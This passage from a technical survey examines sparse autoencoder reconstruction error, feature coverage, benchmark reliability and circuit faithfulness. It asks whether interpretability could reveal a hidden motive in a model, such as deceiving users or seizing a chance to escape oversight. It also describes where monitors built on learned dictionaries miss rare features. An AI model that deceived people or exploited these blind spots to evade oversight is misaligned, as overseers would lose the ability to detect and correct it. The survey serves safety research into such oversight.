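The fitted curve flattens above the nonlinear error. If the trend continues, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave all of the nonlinear error and some linear error. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 also had an error floor, but it did not distinguish between kinds of error. Engels and colleagues' forecast depends on nonlinear error staying constant far beyond the dictionary sizes they tested, and it applies to a fixed number of active features. Nonlinear error was most clearly constant in the middle layers. In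 the other layers they examined, it fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger dictionary's error on each token by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the dictionaries differed greatly in size. On individual tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error barely changed. A developer whose dictionary does badly on some kind of text therefore cannot count on a larger one to fix the problem.

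### What the nonlinear part might be

Engels and colleagues suggest a model in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or any structure that doesn't fit into a few directions. The dictionary learns approximate versions of the $m$ most common features. The error is then

$$x-\hat{x} = \mathrm{Dense}(x) + \Big(\sum_{i\le m} w_i y_i - \sum_{i\le m}\hat{w}_i\hat{y}_i\Big) + \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i$$

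where $y_i$ is the true direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its true strength, and the hats mark the autoencoder's versions. The bracket is what they call introduced error, the autoencoder's mistakes about features it has already learned. They suspect that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error and that the linear error is mostly dense structure and absent features.

Part of their evidence comes from the length of the error. If the feature directions $y_i$ are at right angles and each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, the squared length of their sum is the total of $s_i^2$ over the active features. The dot product of the activation and the probe $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals that total, so a linear probe should easily predict the squared length of a sum of ordinary sparse features. Across 329 autoencoders, linear probes predicted squared length almost perfectly for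 whole activations, but noticeably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error.

They also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear, from the layer 20 dictionary with about 16,000 features. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error consisted only of missing features, one would expect a new autoencoder to explain much more than 46% of it.

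Engels and colleagues tested the split on activations whose contents they knew. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations and hid some of the dictionary's features. They then added noise before the autoencoder to imitate dense structure and after it to imitate introduced error. The estimates correlated with the matching noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. But the method failed when they built activations from random directions. The split therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the ones autoencoders find.

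Engels and colleagues kept the autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the features active in each activation. Total error fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. If the nonlinear error is mostly the autoencoder's own mistakes, many of them must come from the learned directions or the limit on active features, because choosing features more carefully would have fixed the rest. Reconstructions of the model's earlier components did better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

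The nonlinear part of the error can disrupt the model's later computation even if the method introduced it. When Engels and colleagues added either this part or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added.

### Comparing the error with random noise

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that autoencoder errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. He measured the resulting shift in the model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the main stream of activations, the reconstructions shifted the predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points.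 Gurnee called the errors pathological and believed they were systematic.

The comparison depends on what counts as random. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas Gurnee's noise was equally likely to point in any direction, including many that the model barely uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap. They then moved each activation by the same distance along a more realistic direction,

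$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d, \qquad d \propto x_1 - x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. Against this baseline, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, where they tested dictionaries with different numbers of active features, the errors and the realistic noise shifted predictions by nearly the same amount. Engels and colleagues describe the effect as having disappeared, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious, because the results varied considerably between layers and they could not explain why.

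This result makes the errors look less strange, but hardly safer to ignore. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of features. An autoencoder error then disturbs the model about as much as mixing in an equal amount of content from other text.

### Dictionaries for one subject

If much of the linear error comes from missing features, a dictionary that covers fewer subjects should leave less of it. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this with medical text. They trained autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens), and compared them with Google's general-purpose dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner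 ear, while the general dictionary's features that were active on medical text included ones for the word "often" and forms of "get".

The medical dictionaries left a smaller error that was harder to predict linearly, as one would expect if they had learned directions that the general dictionaries missed. But O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries. Their formula defines this as a share of the whole activation's variance, so the nonlinear error must have grown even as the total error shrank. That makes it hard to accept their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features its subject requires, though it may have learned most of the linear ones.

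*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies a similar idea to rare features in Olah's sense. The method uses a small set of examples of a subject, such as toxicity, to retrieve related passages from the model's training text, then continues training a general autoencoder on those passages. Features that are rare in general text are common in the retrieved passages, so the autoencoder is more likely to learn them.

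This makes the choice of training text important when looking for motives. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier finding that dictionaries trained on general text lacked features for a chat model's refusals, while dictionaries trained on chats had them. Refusals are easy to collect, but a developer who wanted a specialised dictionary for an unknown motive would first need text on which the motive is active, and might not know what that text looks like.

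### Could the remainder hide a motive?

A motive could be in the unexplained variance whether that is 20% of the total or 1%, since a motive need not take up much variance. Whether this should worry anyone depends on what the unexplained part is made of. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible reasons for reconstruction errors: poor training, too few active features, a dense signal that autoencoders can't learn, or a mistake in the basic assumptions behind them.

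Introduced error can hide a feature that is in the dictionary, because the feature's entry can fail to become active. This kind of error seems the least worrying, since a reader could at least find out that the model represents the feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a small artificial experiment in which the true features were known and 22 of them closely matched directions in the dictionary. For 2 of the 22, the matching entry in a well-trained dictionary never became active when the true feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17. If the inactive entry were one for deceiving the user, a monitor that watched the dictionary would give no warning during the deception.

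Dense structure is harder to judge because it could be noise or computation that doesn't divide into separate features. A motive spread over many circuits might take the second form. Some evidence suggests that activations have structure beyond a list of features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder features, matching some of the statistics of real ones. Small changes to a real activation have little effect on GPT-2's output until they pass a certain size, but the artificial activations had no such plateau. Simple dense methods don't recover what sparse ones miss, either. With 64 coefficients per activation, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left less error outside the dominant direction than principal component analysis, which rebuilds activations from the directions of greatest variance.

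A motive can escape notice most directly when the dictionary lacks the concept for it, and the size of the reconstruction error is a particularly poor guide to missing concepts. Missing a feature that is active only when the model detects a chance to escape oversight would add almost nothing to the average error on everyday text. A large error can also be unimportant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a case in which the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on its output after the first token, although an ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent it. The dictionary would have scored much worse if it had missed that direction, but researchers would have lost very little.

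Researchers can learn more by testing whether a particular behaviour depends on the remainder, whatever its share of the variance. If a model deceives users in some situation, they can replace its activations with reconstructions and see whether the deception stops. If it does, they can add the linear and nonlinear errors back separately, as Engels and colleagues did for ordinary predictions, to see which restores it. They can only run this test on a behaviour they have already produced.

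## Feature coverage: how many of the model's concepts have been found

Feature coverage is the share of a model's concepts that a dictionary has found:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{true features with a matching entry in the dictionary}}{\text{true features in the model}}$$

Nobody can calculate feature coverage for a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. It also isn't clear how finely such a list should divide concepts. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet becomes two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The data may not show which division is right either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

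Explained variance doesn't measure coverage, because a dictionary can score well while missing a huge number of rare features. To study coverage, researchers have searched dictionaries for concepts that a model clearly has, built artificial activations from features they chose themselves, and compared dictionaries from separate training runs.

### Looking up known concepts

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues tested coverage directly. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token and had the model explain each one from the text that activated it. A person then judged whether any explanation named the concept as the most important part of the feature. A feature for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman, barely counted as a Feynman feature, while one for mid-20th-century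 physicists in general did not count.

Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the training data. Elements that people often write about almost always had one, and obscure elements did not. Larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts, and the relationship was regular enough to state as a rule. If $N_{alive}$ is the number of features that are ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency of slightly less than

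$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{alive}}$$

Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were alive, so its threshold was a little under one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live features. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, since a concept presumably has to appear in it some number of times for an autoencoder to learn it.

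These figures are for one layer of a 2024 model and an early kind of autoencoder. They may also understate what a reader could learn from the dictionary, because several features together can specify a concept that has no feature of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a developer scanning the dictionary for dangerous concepts would have to think of the right combination. The method also starts from concepts that somebody has already thought of, so a developer can use it to look up lying or bioweapons, but not a motive that nobody anticipated.

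### An artificial test with 3,200 known features

Researchers can measure coverage exactly if they make the activations themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features are active in an average sample.

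They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations. TopK keeps the 20 strongest features for every sample. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch of samples, so that 20 is only an average. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first part has to reconstruct activations on its own before the rest adds detail. All four had exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, which is more help than anyone gets with a real model. To score a true feature's recovery, Korznikov and colleagues took its cosine similarity with the closest of the dictionary's directions $d_j$:

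$$\text{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j\,\cos(f_i, d_j)$$

In the more realistic version of the test, the feature probabilities $p_i$ ranged from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, although Matryoshka found a few more of middling frequency and missed some of the most common. Explained variance alone could not have shown that TopK had about five times the coverage of the others.

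Some arithmetic on the published frequencies, which is not a result from the paper, shows how little the rare features matter to an average. Rank the features by frequency and let $A(q)$ be the share of all activity, meaning all the occasions on which any feature is active, that belongs to the most frequent fraction $q$. For log-uniform frequencies that span 4.3 powers of ten,

$$A(q) \approx 1 - 10^{-4.3\,q}$$

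The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. The rarer half accounts for 0.7%. About 20 features are active in each sample, so a feature that is active once in 100,000 samples accounts for about one two-millionth of the activity. Learning it would barely reduce the average error that an autoencoder is trained to minimise.

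The earlier Bayes' rule calculation can be applied here if the motive is equally likely to be any of the 3,200 features. Using the explained variance of 71% as the share inspected would cut a 10% chance to 3.1%, but the true coverage of 9% cuts it only to 9.2%. If the motive is a rare feature, the search gives the developer almost no evidence about whether the model has it.

### When no feature is rare

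Autoencoders also miss features for reasons other than rarity. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which every feature had the same probability of being active, 0.00625. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with anything in the BatchTopK dictionary. These autoencoders had found other directions that rebuilt the activations moderately well. Earlier theoretical work on dictionary learning had shown that the solution may not be unique unless the data meet fairly strong conditions.

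However, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this version. This is the paper's best evidence for sparse autoencoders, because it shows that training for sparse reconstruction can find the true features when none are rare. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other kinds in their later tests.

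A more realistic test might not be harder, although they also argue that it must be because features in real networks are correlated. Their artificial space is very crowded, with 20 features active in 100 dimensions. The dictionaries they trained on Gemma 2 2B had 80 to 320 features active in 2,304 dimensions. If Gemma has about that many true features active at once, its features should interfere with one another less than the artificial ones do.

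Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features arranged in hierarchies. The table gives the results with 20 active features. The right-hand column is the average cosine similarity between true and learned features.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Average similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
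| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

Here the two columns rank the autoencoders in the same order, so explained variance helped identify the better dictionary. But an explained variance of 80% is very misleading when most of the dictionary's directions are far from the true ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one in real language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained three kinds of control. The first has feature directions fixed at random values, so only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, can learn much. The second has a random encoder and learns only directions and thresholds. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the directions move but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

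They compared these controls with fully trained dictionaries on three tests besides reconstruction:

- For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from examples of text that activates it. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy.
- Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature identifies a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5.
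- Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact by altering features, for example moving Paris to Japan, while the model still says that Parisians speak French.

The best control scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. On probing it was 0.69 against 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 against 0.72. These figures are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and each comes from whichever control did best on that test. No single control matched the trained dictionary on everything:

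| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They explained more variance in all 30.

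The controls are also less random than they sound. Interpretability and probing depend only on when a feature is active, and an autoencoder with random directions can still learn that through its encoder. The soft-frozen directions have considerable freedom too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within 0.8 of a given true feature is less than one in $10^{315}$, and conclude that the soft-frozen dictionary could hardly have aligned with real features. But each of its directions can be written as

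$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. If training points $u$ at a true feature, the entry has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have one of about 0.02. Such an entry could be a noisy but useful copy of the feature.

The random encoder is the most informative control because it fixes the contexts in which each feature responds. It had the lowest probing score, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, though that is still a lot for features whose responses were never trained. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 entries will match almost any labelled concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of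 the method itself. A developer who finds a feature that predicts deception needs at least to know whether a partly random dictionary would have contained one that predicts it as well.

### Does better reconstruction improve other scores?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of autoencoders on tests of this kind, *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and scored them on eight measures. Autoencoders with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstruction than several other kinds, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures.

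Enlarging the dictionary improved reconstruction and the average interpretability of features, but for most kinds of autoencoder it made concepts harder to isolate. A major reason is feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has features for "mammal" and "pig". Every pig is a mammal, so the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving "mammal" off whenever "pig" is on. The feature that looks like "mammal" then means "mammal, except for pigs". In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Larger dictionaries have more specific features, which create more opportunities for absorption.

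Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to prevent absorption, since their first, smaller dictionary has to work without the specific entries. Their absorption worsened only slightly as dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues report that they outperformed other designs by 30–40% on absorption and on one of the tests of how well features separate concepts. This is evidence that better architectures help, although the advantage on the separation test did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

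The tests that use labels cover only concepts that researchers can label reliably, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these are a small fraction of the concepts in a language model. A high score can show that a dictionary handles professions and product reviews well, but not how many other concepts it misses.

### An audit of the tests

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had worked on SAEBench, checked whether its scores can be trusted. Chanin reran the tests on one unchanged dictionary, tracked the scores as new autoencoders trained, and compared the scores with the right answers on artificial data.

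Chanin advises against using two tests because they did so badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. Researchers delete the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the confusion goes away. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class, such as nurses, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work. When researchers deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features. Even with 10 deletions, the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

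Matryoshka did best on five SAEBench tests, including these two. Its lead on the other three (absorption, sparse probing and causal editing) is more credible. Chanin found causal editing fairly stable. He did not audit absorption, which he regards as a check for one specific fault.

The remaining tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin calculates that on the original sparse probing test with one feature, two single runs must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.03, between their trained dictionary and their best control, although they averaged over three training runs rather than comparing single runs. Their gap in interpretability was also 0.03, which would count as reliable by the same standard because the threshold for that test is 0.016.

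Mean squared error separated autoencoders more cleanly than any other test. In one experiment, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka from three random starts each and checked which of 34 scores varied more between variants than chance would explain. Only seven did. Four were measures of reconstruction, one was a causal editing score, and two came from sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five. On the original one-feature test, a different variant scored highest for each random start. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction precisely, but it is a poor guide to coverage, and they lack equally precise scores for whether a dictionary has isolated particular concepts.

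On artificial data, dictionaries with higher sparse probing scores tended to have directions closer to the true features, but the scores stopped distinguishing between good dictionaries. With 16 features per concept, nearly every trained autoencoder identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity of their directions to the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

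### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary listed most of a model's features, a second dictionary trained on the same data should list most of the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M.

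Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. Someone who trained only the other autoencoder would have missed the citation feature.

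Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning, applied here as a piece of arithmetic, gives a rough test of whether the dictionaries are sampling one fixed list. Suppose every run finds each true feature with probability $c$, independently of the other runs. A share $c$ of one run's features should then recur in the next, so the Pythia result suggests that $c$ is 42%. After eight more runs, the share of the first run's features that had never recurred should be

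$$(1-0.42)^8 \approx 1.3\%$$

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of features appeared in only one. This share fell slowly as they added more autoencoders, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

The simple picture must therefore be wrong. One possibility is that a fixed list exists but some features are much easier to find than others. This has some support, since the features that all nine runs shared tended to be active often, and the rarest features tended to appear in only one run. But many frequently active features also appeared in only one run. The other possibility is that there is no single list, and each run divides the same space in its own way. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view, and recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not as an exhaustive list. If they are right,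 coverage has no definite denominator, and a claim to have checked 90% of a model's features has no precise meaning.

How much runs disagree depends on the method. Dictionaries that were larger or had more active features shared a smaller proportion of their features, while longer training increased the overlap. The older type of autoencoder, which penalises feature strength, agreed more across runs than the TopK type, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap between small dictionaries of the older type for GPT-2. The dominant-direction problem that Delisle and Tan found affects only about 1% of a typical dictionary, so it can't explain this much disagreement. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they are correct, because two autoencoders with the same bias towards frequent features will miss the same rare ones.

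### Found features that fail to respond

A dictionary can have a feature for a concept that still misses many of the concept's occurrences. Feature sensitivity is the probability that a feature is active on text similar to the text that usually activates it. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading examples that activate it, and those examples can't show where it should have been active but wasn't.

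In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity in Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, had the model write ten similar ones and counted how many of these activated the feature. They avoided written descriptions of features because a poor description could also have caused a failure. To check that the new passages were similar enough, they had people compare passages that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that had activated the feature.

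Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those of about a million. It also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven kinds of autoencoder from SAEBench, including Matryoshka. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more concepts but detect each less reliably. Even among the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages.

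These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still responded to short excerpts. In the million-feature dictionaries, these conditions excluded 79% of features. They would have excluded any feature for a motive that was active only once in a million tokens.

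## Circuits: how much behaviour they explain

Explained variance and feature coverage describe what a model represents, but a motive also has to affect what the model does. To trace that effect, researchers look for circuits and score them mainly by their faithfulness. They choose a narrow task, collect prompts for it and pick a performance metric. They then compare the intact model's score with its score after they ablate everything outside the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that only faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the full model.

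### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. The paper measured the logit difference, which in this example is Mary's logit minus John's. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

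The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads detect that John's name has already appeared. Others use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from John. The last group, the name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads by replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This is mean ablation. It deletes information that varies between the sentences, such as which name occurs twice, and keeps information that they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. If $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the full model, the faithfulness gap is

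$$|F(M)-F(C)| = |3.56-3.10| = 0.46$$

The gap is 13% of the full model's score, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure covers only the attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the model's other processing blocks, its MLPs, running as usual. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all.

### Completeness and backup parts

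A faithful circuit can still be a poor account of the model. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either one works. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

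They therefore added a test of completeness. For any set $K$ of parts in the circuit, they removed $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compared what was left:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

A complete circuit scores close to zero for every set $K$, but there are far too many sets to try them all. Wang and colleagues found small differences for sets they chose at random or by removing one type of head at a time. But when they searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score on the task. These sets mixed heads of several types and usually had no clear interpretation.

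They also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it looked at least as good as the fuller circuit, but the completeness test easily showed that it was incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes backups as OR gates, in which any one of several paths is enough, and reports that these gates typically connect duplicate routes to the same function. A developer who disabled a circuit for deception would therefore need to know whether the model had another.

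The completeness score is also flawed, because any circuit with poor faithfulness must have poor completeness too. When $K$ is empty, the completeness formula reduces to the faithfulness gap. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit can therefore count as incomplete because it contains too much. Removing an irrelevant part that hurts performance can make the circuit "complete".

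Wang and colleagues had better evidence of understanding than either score, because their account correctly predicted a new failure. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead did not cause a similar increase.

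### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests whether researchers have found the right parts of a model, but not whether they have correctly described what those parts do. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the description as well. Researchers first state which property of the input each part responds to, then replace the part's activation with one from a different input that has the same property. For parts that supposedly don't matter, they use activations from arbitrary inputs. If the description is right, these swaps should not hurt the model's performance.

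Wang and colleagues used the same principle to test their hypothesis that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions had little effect. Using outputs with altered positions reproduced most of the damage they had seen from disrupting the next stage of the circuit.

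Causal scrubbing gives its result as a percentage of loss explained. Let $L_{model}$ be the model's ordinary prediction loss, $L_{abl}$ the loss when the activations under study carry no information about the input, and $L_{scrub}$ the loss after the swaps. Then

$$\text{loss explained} = \frac{L_{abl}-L_{scrub}}{L_{abl}-L_{model}}$$

If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.5 under ablation and is 3.4 after scrubbing, the description explains 20%. The formula is the same as for loss recovered, but a high score is harder to get because the description must correctly identify which inputs are interchangeable.

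Some well-known explanations do badly on this measure. Induction heads, found in many language models, continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in a text, they help predict "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from when GPT-4 was the leading model, one participant estimated that this description explains 10–20% of the loss that the heads account for, and another said that this matched their causal scrubbing results. The heads must therefore do much more than simple induction. In the same dialogue, describing a head in GPT-2 small as stopping the model from repeating earlier words explained 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text, but only 30–40% when the researchers also specified what determines where the head attends.

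Causal scrubbing also takes so much compute that it is often impractical. It treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues reran the evaluation of the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. Some variants gave scores above 100%, and others below zero.

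Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from a single other sentence rather than an average, and fell again when they ablated at every token instead of only at the tokens outside the circuit. The variant that best matched the original claim, with connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

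The score also depended on how many sentences were averaged. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum version of the paper, reports that averaging only about four sentences reproduces the published 87%, and that larger samples give higher scores. It suggests this is because an average over a few sentences still carries traces of particular names, which push the model toward particular wrong answers.

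Circuit scores also suffer from the averaging problem that Heimersheim found in explained variance. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives

$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} \approx 89\%$$

but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method produced substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Individual prompts varied widely, with a few extreme cases in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matched the model on average but not on many single sentences. An average of this kind would be poor support for a claim that a model never does something.

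These differences arise partly because the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew the right circuit in advance. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that signal with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection, but replacing it with the signal from another prompt preserves the information, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but each scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues compared its result with the circuit required by the type of ablation it used.

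A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation, and it also depends on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find indirect-object circuits in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a circuit found on sentences about two people scored −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. But it scored only 0.07 on the sentences it was found on, so these figures are stronger evidence that an automatic search can fail badly at a fixed circuit size than that good circuits generalise poorly.

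### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make such results comparable. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the models, the tasks and the ablations. It defines faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

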